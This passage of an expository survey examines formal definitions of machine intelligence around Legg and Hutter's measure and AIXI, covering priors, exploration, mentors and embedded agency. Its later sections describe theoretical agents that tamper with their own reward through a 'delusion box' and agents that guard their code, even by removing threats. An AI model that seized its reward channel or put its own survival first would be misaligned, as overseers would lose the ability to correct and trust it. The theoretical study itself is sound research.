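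De Neufville recalls writing only a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. Metaculus also compares teams of ten professionals and ten top bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from luck, though four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

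An AI superforecaster is usually an ordinary language model with a program that leads it through a long research process (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). It therefore acts in a limited way, by choosing what to look up. This gives it better evidence but doesn't affect the events it predicts.

Nobody could have listed these events when the models were built, so the results are evidence against the view that machines can't make useful predictions about an open world. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the forecasts are only probabilities, but so are the professionals' forecasts. The contests are easier than ordinary life in some respects, because people choose the questions, each question has a definite answer, and a bad forecast loses only points.

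A contest also can't score forecasts about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Suppose a government is deciding whether to raise a tax and wants to know how prices would change in each case. The contest can score only the forecast for the option the government chooses, but the government needs both forecasts to decide.

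## Do all computable environments together stand in for the open world?

Forecasters make predictions about one world, but Legg and Hutter's formula scores an agent across every computable environment. Legg and Hutter expect that an agent able to deal with a wide range of these environments would also function well in the real universe. They could be wrong if no program can describe the world, if the world hardly affects the score, or if the mistakes an agent has to make to learn have bad consequences in the world.

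### Whether a program could describe the world

A universe would be uncomputable if no program could calculate the probabilities of future events to any desired precision. Legg and Hutter reply that standard physics contains no uncomputable law and that no experiment points to one. Quantum theory and chaotic systems can be extremely hard to compute, but that doesn't make them uncomputable. A quantum computer may be faster than an ordinary one, but an ordinary one could compute the same things given enough time.

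Legg and Hutter think the discovery of an uncomputable physical process would probably lead to a new model of computation, on which they could base a new version of their measure. Even without one, they argue, a computable approximation of the universe would be very accurate in a huge range of situations, because every known physical law is computable.

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes the assumption that the universe is computable as more philosophical than practical, since nobody can prove it. *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) offers a physical argument for it. By one estimate, the universe holds at most 10⁹⁰ bits of information. It would then have a finite number of possible states, and a finite table could list what follows each one. A program can contain any finite table, so the universe would be computable.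 But the table would need about 2^(10⁹⁰) entries, far more than the universe could hold.

A process can belong to Legg and Hutter's set even if new kinds of thing keep appearing in it and past records may not reveal what comes next. This answers part of Landgrebe and Smith's case that mathematics can't represent open systems because they have these properties. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) mentions an environment that rewards the agent for saying correctly whether the number of the current round is prime or composite. Every round poses a new question, but the program is only a few lines long. A program also doesn't need a variable for everything that might emerge when it runs. If a computer could simulate every particle in a playground, the simulated children could invent a game that the programmer had never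 heard of.

But a program that computes the world may exist even if nobody can find or run it. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Forecasting 20 days further ahead would then require measurements about a thousand times as precise, even if meteorologists knew every law involved. Legg and Hutter don't need to have the program, because their formula only defines a score. Landgrebe and Smith's complaint is about what engineers can build, and engineers can't build anything with a program they don't have.

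Legg and Hutter's point about approximation is also weaker when mistakes cannot be undone. For example, a robot following a map of a mountain path can fall off a cliff at the one place where the map is wrong, even if the map is accurate for 10 kilometres.

### How much the world counts

As a member of the set, the real world contributes only one term to an infinite sum. An environment with a complexity of 100 bits has a weight of 2^(−100), or about 8 in 10³¹. Nobody knows the complexity of the real world as an agent experiences it. The laws of physics may be short, but a program for the environment would also have to compute what this particular agent perceives.

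In *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), Samuel Alexander objects that the formula favours agents that do well in simple environments. He writes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on its results in the simpler ones. Each complex environment has a tiny weight, but that alone doesn't establish his claim, because there are so many of them. If one in a thousand of all possible 100-bit strings were the shortest programs for different environments, those environments would have a combined weight of one thousandth.

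Hibbard makes the safer claim that, whatever the reference machine, a finite number of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of the score, because the weights have a finite sum. That number could be enormous, but the real world is presumably a single complicated environment, so it would still contribute almost nothing to the score. An agent can therefore score very high and be useless in the real world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a self-driving car operated by AIXI, which a sensible passenger would refuse to ride in. Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving, but it starts with a good deal of knowledge about Earth.

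Hibbard also questions whether simple environments should count for more. Occam's razor is a reason for an agent to prefer short programs when it is trying to explain what it has seen. But in Legg and Hutter's formula, the programs are the environments used to test the agent, and longer ones tend to be harder, so arguably they deserve more weight. He accepts that weight can't keep increasing with length, since the weights of infinitely many environments can have a finite sum only if they eventually shrink towards zero.

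Giving every environment the same weight would make the measure useless. Hibbard proved a "no free lunch" theorem for agents that act in environments with a finite number of states. If environments never repeat a state, and all environments of the same size count equally, then every agent gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1, that score is 1/2.

The proof pairs each environment that gives a reward of 1 for some action in some state with one that gives 0 for that action and is otherwise identical. The agent behaves the same way in both until it reaches that state, which it can reach only once, so any gain in one environment is offset by a loss in the other. The agent can't tell from past experience which of the two it is in. Hibbard thinks the physical universe never repeats a state either, because of the second law of thermodynamics. People can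 still learn because new situations resemble old ones.

Legg and Hutter were therefore right to reply to Edmonds that the theorem doesn't apply to unequal weights. They add that a more general theorem might limit what computable agents can score, though they know of none. If someone proved such a limit and people scored above it, the human mind must do something no computer can. But their reply rules out only equal weights. Many unequal weightings let an agent learn from the past, and these weightings can rank the same agents in different orders.

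### How a reference machine can decide the score

Hibbard showed that the choice of reference machine can greatly distort the measure. For any environment, he constructs a machine that makes the score depend almost entirely on performance in that environment. The table applies his method to chess.

| Program | What the machine does | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| The single bit 1 | Runs the game of chess | 1/2 |
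| Between 1 and 20 zeros, then a 1 | Nothing | 0 |
| 21 zeros, then any program | Runs that program as an ordinary machine would | At most 1/2,097,152 |

An agent's score is then half of what it earns at chess, plus less than a millionth from everything else. If winning earns the full reward, Deep Blue scores about 1/2, which is nearly the maximum, and a simple learner that loses every game scores almost nothing. Legg and Hutter had ranked the simple learner above Deep Blue.

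A measure that uses a single deterministic environment can't distinguish an intelligent agent from a recording of its actions. Alexander proves that in any such environment, every agent has a counterpart that ignores its perceptions, repeats the agent's actions from memory and earns the same reward. For example, against a chess program that always gives the same replies, a recording of one winning game would score as well as Deep Blue.

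Changing the machine can add a fixed number of bits to an environment's Kolmogorov complexity, and 21 extra bits reduce the environment's weight by a factor of about two million. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that a different machine can change how agents rank, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Excluding Hibbard's machine, which is plainly contrived, requires a rule for what counts as contrived.

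### AIXI with bad initial beliefs

The choice of machine also affects AIXI's behaviour, because AIXI uses the weights as its prior (its beliefs before it has seen anything). In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that an unlucky or malicious choice can make AIXI behave almost arbitrarily badly. Legg and Hutter had earlier described AIXI, in *Universal Intelligence*, as what might be considered the perfect theoretical artificial intelligence.

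Their main construction, the "dogmatic prior", starts with any computable policy, however poor, and adds a special environment to AIXI's usual mixture of environments. The special environment behaves like the usual mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives no further reward once the agent deviates. It gets a weight of 1/2, and the usual mixture gets a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number. AIXI then follows the policy for as long as it expects doing so to earn more than ε reward per round, where the maximum is 1.

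Suppose a room has two levers. The left one gives a reward of 0.1 per round and the right one would give 0.9, but the policy is always to pull the left. If ε is 0.01, AIXI assigns a probability of about 99 per cent to the right lever ending all reward. Even if the right lever would give the maximum reward of 1 in every other case, AIXI expects less than 0.01 from it, so it pulls the left one forever. Experience never changes that probability, because the special environment and the usual mixture predict the same results for an agent that only pulls left.

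Solomonoff induction is much less vulnerable to a bad prior because its data arrive whatever it predicts. Leike and Hutter note that when the sequence is deterministic, changing the universal machine changes the number of errors only by a constant. AIXI, however, discovers its errors only if it takes actions that reveal them, and a bad prior can stop it from taking those actions. Even when it only has to predict bits, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI get just a third of them right, which is worse than random guessing. AIXI avoids this problem if it maximizes only the next reward, because the threat of later punishment then has no effect.

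AIXI can score almost as low as possible on Legg and Hutter's measure if it is built on a bad machine and the measure uses an ordinary one. Changing the measure's machine can bring nearly any computable policy, including doing nothing, arbitrarily close to the highest score. AIXI is guaranteed the highest score only when it uses the same machine as the measure.

Leike and Hutter give a second construction for an AIXI that lives for a fixed number of rounds. They put a series of bits in front of every program, one bit for each round, and each bit determines whether the agent's two actions swap meanings in that round. Every possible series has equal weight, so whatever one action does in one program, the other action does in an equally weighted program. The agent's choice therefore makes no difference on average, and every policy is optimal.

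In 2002 Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This seemed to support AIXI without depending on a particular machine, until Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that always presses the same button. If a rival does better than a given policy in some environment, the two must act differently at some point. There is a computable environment that leads both to that point, then gives the maximum reward forever to an agent that acts as the given policy does and nothing to one that acts otherwise. The rival does worse there, so it doesn't beat the given policy overall.

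Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory" that depends on the reference machine. They showed that the mathematics alone doesn't select a sensible machine, but they didn't show that AIXI would fail on one.

### The search for a natural machine

One idea is to allow only machines that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, using short programs. This isn't enough to exclude the dogmatic prior. If ε is 0.001, the bad machine needs only about 10 extra bits to imitate the standard one. The standard machine needs more bits to imitate the bad one, but not many more if the policy the bad machine favours is as simple as doing nothing. Somebody also has to choose the standard machine, which is the original problem again.

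Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a universal machine. He used the lengths of the programs that let one machine simulate another to define the probability of moving between them, then looked for a stable distribution over all machines. Leike and Hutter call the attempt remarkable but unsuccessful, because no such distribution exists.

Hibbard suggests an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic, arguing that numbers describe much of the physical world. He would also set a minimum and maximum program length, so that a few tiny environments couldn't dominate the score. His proposal makes the measure more relevant to our world by building in knowledge of it. But the score would still depend on which language the testers chose, as it does in Schaul and colleagues' games.

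Alexander replaces numerical weights with a vote among environments. Each deterministic environment votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it. With a finite number of voters, a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow implies that any rule meeting certain reasonable conditions makes one environment a dictator that decides every comparison. With infinitely many voters, some rules meet the conditions without a dictator, but mathematicians have proved that nobody can write down a concrete example of one. Different rules can also rank the same two agents in opposite orders. Alexander accepts both drawbacks, and thinks it is better to leave arbitrary choices open than to hide them inside a definition.

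### Whether to average at all

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski question the use of an average. They describe Legg and Hutter's formula as an ordinary Bayesian criterion, which assigns probabilities to the possible states of the world and averages the results. They know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real. In their view, simplicity and complexity exist side by side throughout nature, as when elementary particles combine into planets.

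Decision theorists also use criteria that need no probabilities. Maximin chooses the action with the best worst case. Minimax regret considers how far each action could fall short of the best action for the actual state, and chooses the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. Suppose a farmer has to choose between three crops, and thinks a dry year is 80 per cent likely:

| Crop | Yield in a dry year | Yield in a wet year | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
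|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 7 | 3 | 6.2 | 3 | 3 |

Crop A is best on average, crop B by maximin and crop C by minimax regret. Dominitz and Manski consider all three criteria reasonable and none more intelligent than the others. If they are right, a high Υ shows success by one criterion rather than intelligence as such.

Neither worst-case reward nor regret can replace the average over all computable environments. Some of those environments never give any reward, so every policy has the same worst case. For any policy, there is also an environment that gives the full reward only to an agent that enters a long code, which the policy is very unlikely to do. Every policy's regret can therefore be arbitrarily close to the maximum.

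The alternatives work only with a narrower set of possibilities, and Dominitz and Manski believe that intelligence matters in choosing this set. In their view, an intelligent decision maker shouldn't rule out possibilities without good reason, or take seriously those that credible information rules out. They admit that this only moves the vagueness from "intelligent" to "credible" and "realistic". Still, their criticism identifies a choice that Legg and Hutter's agent doesn't make. The agent can learn which environment it is in, but the formula fixes the set of environments and their weights.

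### The thirteenth note

In Legg and Hutter's game with twenty $10 notes, the intelligent answer in the thirteenth round is "yes", even though it gets the player shot. Their formula supports this verdict because it averages over environments and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. A program in which "yes" always wins is shorter than one in which "yes" is fatal in round 13. A program in which "no" is fatal in that round is about as long as the one in which "yes" is, so refusing the thirteenth note isn't safer on average.

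This is a fair way to treat a trap that nothing could have revealed, but many real traps come with warnings. A person might notice the gun, or wonder why a stranger was giving away $200, using years of knowledge about people that AIXI doesn't have when it starts.

### Where AIXI is guaranteed to learn

The convergence proof that Legg and Hutter cited for AIXI covers prediction and classification problems, "bandit" problems (in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines), and ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Researchers in this field call such a process ergodic if an agent can get from any state to any other, which means the agent may lose time by making a mistake but can always recover.

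The guarantee doesn't hold when environments can contain traps. For example, an agent might face two doors, one leading to the maximum reward forever and the other to no reward forever. The good door is on the left in one environment and on the right in another. The agent can find out which environment it is in only by going through a door, and then it can't go back. No agent can therefore be sure of doing as well as possible in both. The set of all computable environments includes both, so the theorem doesn't apply to the set as a whole, as Leike and Hutter note.

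The guarantee also depends on the prior. Leike and Hutter show that a dogmatic prior can make AIXI play a bad slot machine forever, as long as the machine pays something. An agent does become optimal if its beliefs cover only ergodic Markov decision processes and its planning horizon grows without limit, but its designer has then assumed that the world contains no traps.

### Optimal from here on

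Lattimore and Hutter studied a more modest goal called asymptotic optimality. At each moment, they compare the future reward the agent can expect with the most that any policy could get from the agent's present position. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap shrinks to zero in every environment in the set. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the gap's average over time shrink to zero in each environment, so the agent can make infinitely many bad mistakes as long as they become rare enough.

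By this standard, an agent that has walked into an inescapable trap counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and think it is probably unavoidable when an agent must learn in environments with traps.

Even this goal is hard to reach. They proved that no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal across all deterministic computable environments if the discount on future rewards is computable. Suppose going up always gives a reward of 1/2 and going down gives nothing. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of downward moves. But another environment could look identical up to that point and give a reward of 1 in every later round once the agent has gone down enough times in a row. The agent never goes down for long enough to discover this, so it keeps getting 1/2 when it could be getting nearly twice as much.

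With an ordinary geometric discount, an agent can be weakly optimal, but only if it is uncomputable. If a program determines the agent's next action, an environment can calculate that action and reward only the alternatives. With a discount that makes an agent look further ahead as it ages, even uncomputable agents can fail to be weakly optimal.

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly optimal, but Laurent Orseau proved that it isn't, because it eventually stops exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate how this can happen to a simplified version of AIXI with a discount factor of 0.9. A safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. A second action gives a reward of 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the reward staying at 0 forever.

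| | Value of trying the second action | Value of staying with the safe action |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | At least 0.59 | 0.50 |
| After a failed try in round 100 | At most about 0.46 | 0.50 |

The agent should experiment early on. After a failure in round 100, it is about 99 per cent sure that the second action will never produce a reward, so it has no reason to try again. If the action begins to produce rewards in round 101, the agent never finds out, even though it is still acting as well as possible given its beliefs.

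Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, avoided the 2011 impossibility result with Inq, an agent that acts partly at random. Random exploration can become rarer without ever stopping, for example if its probability is 1/2 in round 2, 1/3 in round 3 and so on. Inq is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn, and it considers expeditions of every length because some discoveries require many unrewarding steps in a row. The proof that Inq becomes strongly optimal assumes that it doesn't look further and further ahead over time.

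### Curiosity and the cat

Cohen, Catt and Hutter then showed a drawback of this success. As a child, one of them had wondered whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. A strongly optimal agent would have to test such a possibility, even if the test could destroy it.

Their 2020 theorem assumes that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, and that its actual environment never offers it nearly maximal reward for the rest of time. Under these assumptions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or incapacitated. By "incapacitated" they mean that it no longer gets any recognisable opportunity to destroy itself with more than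 a negligible chance of success. Since even a pen can be lethal, a capable agent in the real world would have to lose an enormous amount of ability to be incapacitated in this sense.

The proof relies on a lemma that the agent must "try everything". Suppose the agent tried some course of action only a finite number of times. In some computable environment, identical to the actual one so far, the next attempt would bring maximal reward forever. By never making it, the agent would fall short of the optimum there, so a strongly optimal agent has to keep trying every computable course of action in every situation that keeps recurring. If one of them has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time, the probability of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most about 1 in 23,000, and it falls toward zero as the attempts continue.

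A similar result holds for weakly optimal agents. Cohen and colleagues add that every asymptotically optimal agent known at the time, including Inq, has this problem even without the assumption about maximal reward. AIXI can avoid the problem because it may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, a choice they consider reasonable.

The theorem implies that in an open world with lasting dangers, no agent can start without assumptions about its world, be certain of eventually mastering it and stay safe while learning, all at once. This is not an objection to Υ as a score, since AIXI gets the highest score without exploring everything.

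### Caution and mentors

Most proposals for safe exploration give the agent some information about its world or limit what it may try. Cohen and colleagues list several, including having the agent practise in a simulator, as some driving systems do, and restricting it to actions that will probably let it return to where it was.

Another approach is pessimism, in which the agent judges each action by the worst result it considers credible. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 0.5 per round on a familiar route. It is 95 per cent sure that a new route would give 0.9 per round, but sees a 5 per cent chance that the route would destroy it and leave it with no reward. The new route has the higher expected reward, 0.855 against 0.5, but a pessimistic robot stays on the old one. If the new route is safe, the robot may never find out. Pessimism also requires the agent to dismiss most computable environments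 as not credible, since every action is fatal in some of them.

Cohen and colleagues propose Mentee, an idealised agent that explores by letting a mentor choose its actions. The mentor could be a person or an existing system that people trust. Mentee hands over control more often when it expects to learn more about the environment or the mentor's behaviour. When it keeps control, it chooses whatever it believes will earn the most reward. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the long run, Mentee does at least as well as its mentor and almost never needs to ask for help. In a simple simulated environment with a trap and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

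This guarantee is weaker than optimality, because Mentee may never discover something its mentor wouldn't try. It also applies only in the long run, so Mentee could still make a fatal mistake along the way. The mentor has to be safe, though not necessarily an expert, so an agent learning surgery should have a surgeon as its mentor.

Kosoy proved a stronger result for a simpler setting, in which the agent can see the full state of an environment with finitely many states. Her agent takes an action in a given state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there. If the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action, the agent's total loss compared with the best policy is finite. The method doesn't work in an environment that keeps producing new states, because the agent will usually be in a state where it has never seen the mentor act.

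A mentor could instead watch the agent and veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues prefer this when the mentor can reliably recognise danger, because it interferes less with an agent that is already doing well. But in a complex environment, a mentor may have avoided a deadly series of actions only because it was too complicated to think of, and may not recognise it when the agent begins it.

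## What happens when the agent is part of its environment?

AIXI and universal intelligence both assume that the agent and the environment only exchange signals. An AIXI agent that walks off a cliff therefore stops receiving reward but keeps choosing actions, with its policy and computing power intact. Wyeth and Hutter, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses the buttons but has no reason to think that the game is simulating him. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call such agents "dualistic" and contrast one, Alexei, with Emmy, an agent who is part of the world she acts in.

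A warehouse robot is in Emmy's position. A forklift can crush it, heat can corrupt its memory, and it may be able to change its own program. It is also smaller than the world it has to model. A memory of n bits has 2ⁿ possible states, which is too few to represent every state of a world that contains that memory and anything else. The robot may also be able to reach the physical device that supplies its reward.

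Soares's *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* separates the problem of inferring a universe that contains and computes the agent from that of achieving complex goals there. Demski and Garrabrant list four problems for an embedded agent: how to make decisions, how to model a world larger than itself, how to pass its goals on to an improved successor, and how to stop its own parts from working against one another.

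### Reward within the agent's reach

Legg and Hutter admitted that a separate goal system would be more accurate, but they made the goal system part of the environment so that an agent couldn't give itself the maximum reward, which they compared to taking drugs. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because some computable environments contain a reward mechanism that the agent can tamper with.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) works out how different agents would respond to such an opportunity. It divides the environment into an inner environment and a "delusion box", through which every observation passes to the agent. One part of each action affects the inner environment, and the other is a program for the box, which can rewrite what the agent observes. At first the box leaves observations unchanged.

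| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward it receives | Sets its reward to 1 in every round |
| Goal-seeking | Its chance of soon observing that it has reached its goal | Shows itself the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
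| Knowledge-seeking | The number of possible environments it can rule out | Makes no lasting use of it |

The reward-seeking agent doesn't have to be certain that the box exists to use it. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and let r be the average reward it expects if the box exists but goes unused. Using the box is worth at least P, because the agent gets a reward of 1 if the box is there. Leaving the box alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), even if the agent would get perfect rewards in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. If r is 0.5, this threshold is two thirds.

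The goal-seeking agent can need much less evidence, because the value it places on reaching the goal halves with every step of delay. Suppose its goal is to see a tidy room. Tidying the room takes ten steps, but the box can show the agent a tidy room in one. The agent will use the box by the time it thinks the chance that the box exists is more than 1 in 512.

Muehlhauser (2013), in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, compares these agents to rats that could stimulate the reward circuitry in their own brains in a 1954 experiment. Researchers call this behaviour "wireheading". Ring and Orseau also mention human drug use, but point out that the reward-seeking agent can still reason and see the world, since it only has to overwrite its reward. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their other observations too, so they can no longer see the world.

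The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that it may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. This is doubtful because the agent's only goal is to gain knowledge. Moreover, any observation that rules out possible programs counts as knowledge, so the agent would learn a great deal from watching endless coin tosses, whereas Schmidhuber's curious agent would lose interest. Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than theorems. Their argument about knowledge-seeking covers only an idealised agent that can already predict the results of its actions.

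Legg and Hutter's formula can't count using a delusion box as a failure. It adds up the rewards that reach the agent, so in an environment with a box, an agent that finds and uses it gets the highest score.

### Agents with something to lose

Ring and Orseau next made their agents mortal by storing each agent's code in the inner environment, where other things can overwrite it. A computer with unlimited speed still runs the code from outside the environment.

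A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box can now lose its perfect rewards if its code changes. In the case Ring and Orseau analyse, the only possible change turns the agent into a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and gets nothing from the box. The agent's best policy is therefore the same as that of an agent that aims only to keep its code intact. Such an agent can be very capable, because protecting itself may require it to understand its surroundings and plan far ahead.

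The other agents face harder choices. A prediction-seeking agent has to look at the world to notice danger, but the world is harder to predict than the box. A goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating before retreating into the box. Even an agent whose only goal is survival may, like AIXI, stop exploring too early. It may permanently avoid an action that once seemed likely to delete its code for a step.

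### A utility function over the world

Hibbard's solution is to compute utility from the agent's model of the world. The delusion box then no longer attracts the agent, because an illusion leaves the real world unchanged. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he gives his health and relationships as examples of things he cares about now, and he considers this kind of utility function the natural way to avoid wireheading.

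The solution depends on an accurate model. Hibbard gives the example of a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. Hibbard considers this a much simpler kind of failure than wireheading.

The designer also needs a way to find the valued things in the agent's model, usually before the agent has learned it. Suppose utility depends on the number of healthy dogs in a kitchen. The agent might learn to represent the kitchen as a few hundred objects, as a huge number of particles, or as numbers that match no human concept. None of these models has to contain anything labelled "dog". If the designer's rule identifies dogs by how they look on camera, a picture of a dog will count as a dog, and the agent has a reason to use the box again. If the rule refers to particles, it may stop working when the agent adopts a better theory of physics.

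Because of these difficulties, the choice between reward and utility depends on what the definition is for. Utility is better in principle for designing an agent, because people usually want the room to be tidy, not just to look tidy to the robot. Reward has an advantage for testing, because a tester can set the same task for a dog and a program without understanding how either represents the world. She can also inspect the room herself and keep the score where the agent can't reach it. She then needs to recognise a tidy room in her own model of the world, but not in the agent's.

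### Space-time embedded intelligence

A computer outside the environment still did the mortal agents' computation. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removed that computer. The paper built its definition in several steps, starting with universal intelligence and "bounded optimality", an idea from the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

Russell asked which program would perform best on a particular computer. The program runs for a fixed time in each round, such as a hundredth of a second, and a default action is used if it hasn't finished, which AIXI never would. Orseau and Ring then gave the environment access to the agent's memory. In each round, the agent proposes a program to run next, and the environment returns the one it will actually run, which may be the proposed program, a damaged copy, or a version that people have improved. Neither AIXI nor the Gödel machine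 can predict such outside changes to itself.

In the last step, the environment carries out the agent's computation as well. The formula no longer needs separate actions and observations, because both are changes to the bits that make up the agent:

π* := arg max_{π₁} V(π₁)

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) := Σ_{πₜ} ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π₁ | The agent's initial program, which has a maximum length |
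| πₜ | The contents of the agent's part of the world at step t |
| ρ | The probability of those contents, given everything that came before |
| u | The utility of the history so far, between 0 and 1 |
| γₜ | How much step t counts |
| V | The total utility to expect from then on |
| π* | The best initial program |

The formula covers everything that could happen to the agent's bits in the next step, weights each possibility by its probability, and adds the utility at that step to the utility expected later. It has no separate limit on computing time, because if an agent thinks for too long, the world will have changed before it acts.

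Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of on-or-off cells in which each cell's next state depends on its eight neighbours. The agent starts as a square of cells. Its utility is 1 while a certain pattern of cells, its "heart", remains intact, and 0 otherwise. Small moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart.

Suppose only the next three steps count, with a weight of 1/3 each. An unprotected heart that has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each step has a value of (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512)/3, or about 0.65. Another design begins by building a wall. It has only a 70 per cent chance of surviving the first step but is safe afterwards, so its value is 0.7, which is higher than the unprotected heart's even though building the wall makes the first step more dangerous.

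Once the agent starts interacting with its surroundings, the boundary between them may disappear. The heart may drift away from the cells where it started, and πₜ may cover the entire grid. Orseau and Ring point out that it is then unclear what the agent is and what it means for the agent to live or die.

They also show that if environments contain the agents' code, no reward-seeking agent can be as good as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. For any agent, some environment detects its code and gives it no reward, while giving every other agent the maximum reward.

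Orseau and Ring call their definition the first formal measure of intelligence for fully embedded agents. Their measure, V, assigns a number to any initial program, but only for one utility function, so measuring general ability would require averaging over many goals. The number also depends on ρ, which can combine many possible worlds but should reflect what people know about the actual one. They admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ".

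A pattern can earn a high value without being intelligent. In the Game of Life, a two-by-two block of live cells never changes if nothing touches it. If that block is the heart and the rest of the grid is empty, doing nothing earns the highest possible value. Wyeth and Hutter think the definition captures all the problems of embeddedness, but because it assumes so little, they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence. The block example supports their doubt, since V measures how well an initial pattern suits its world, whether or not intelligence is the reason.

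### Optimizing systems without an agent

Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, considers a whole physical system, including both whatever does the optimizing and whatever it works on, without singling out an agent even at the start. An optimizing system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, despite disturbances along the way.

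One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It begins with a guess, x, and repeatedly moves x a small distance down the slope of (x² − 2)². If x starts at 1, it moves first to 1.004 and keeps going until it is very close to 1.41421. If someone changes x to 3 while the program is running, the next values are about 2.92 and 2.84, and the program still arrives at the right answer.

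The program fails from some initial numbers, although Flint writes that any will do. It stops at 0 because the slope there is flat. From −1 it reaches the negative root, and from 100 it overshoots by more with each step. The program is still an optimizing system, but its basin is smaller than he states. His account also covers irreversible damage, since he says that a system "dies" when something pushes it out of its basin.

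A team of builders and their materials also form an optimizing system, because the builders will replace a wall that someone removes overnight. Billiard balls in motion don't form one, since moving one ball changes where they all stop. A bottle of water with a cap isn't an optimizing system, because the cap keeps water in but can't bring back a molecule that has escaped. A tree is an optimizing system, although nobody can divide it into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized.

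Daniel Filan raised the problem that Yudkowsky's definition might count a person's liver as an optimizer for wealth, since people can't earn money without one. Flint can deal with this problem because he looks at robustness rather than improbability. He answers that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and he compares asking whether the liver does the optimizing to asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

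Flint compares optimizing systems in three respects. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand and how large they can be. Duality is how clearly the system divides into an optimizer and the thing it optimizes. Retargetability is whether a tiny change can give the system a new target.

A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom by itself. A robot whose goal is to move the ball there makes the system more robust, because it can lift the ball over a barrier. The robot also adds weaknesses, since changing a few bits of its memory might disable it or make it carry the ball to the highest point.

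Flint doesn't combine these three qualities into a score. Retargetability comes closest to Legg and Hutter's requirement that an agent be able to achieve many goals. Flint's definition covers far more than intelligence, since even the ball without the robot is a weak optimizing system. But it excludes a network that only recognises faces in pictures, which Flint still counts as AI.

### AIXI as part of what it predicts

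AIXI considers only computable environments, but AIXI itself isn't computable. Genewein and colleagues point out that it therefore can't consider an environment that contains AIXI or another agent like it.

The most direct solution is to let the agent predict its own actions along with its perceptions, as if one program produced both. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent "joint AIXI". Its actions become evidence about the world, because programs that predicted them gain weight. Researchers usually assumed this approach would fail, but nobody had analysed it in detail.

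Wyeth and Hutter found that joint AIXI can fail to learn even an environment that just copies the agent's actions. The agent sees 1 when it chooses 1 and 0 when it chooses 0. Ordinary AIXI learns this rule whatever actions it takes. But for some series of actions, joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident that its next perception will match its action.

The failure comes from how the agent handles programs that might stop producing output. Because of them, its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. If it gives 0.6 to a 1 and 0.2 to a 0, for example, rescaling these to 0.75 and 0.25 makes them add up to 1. Wyeth and Hutter proved that with this correction the agent learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. They don't know whether this is also true of random environments.

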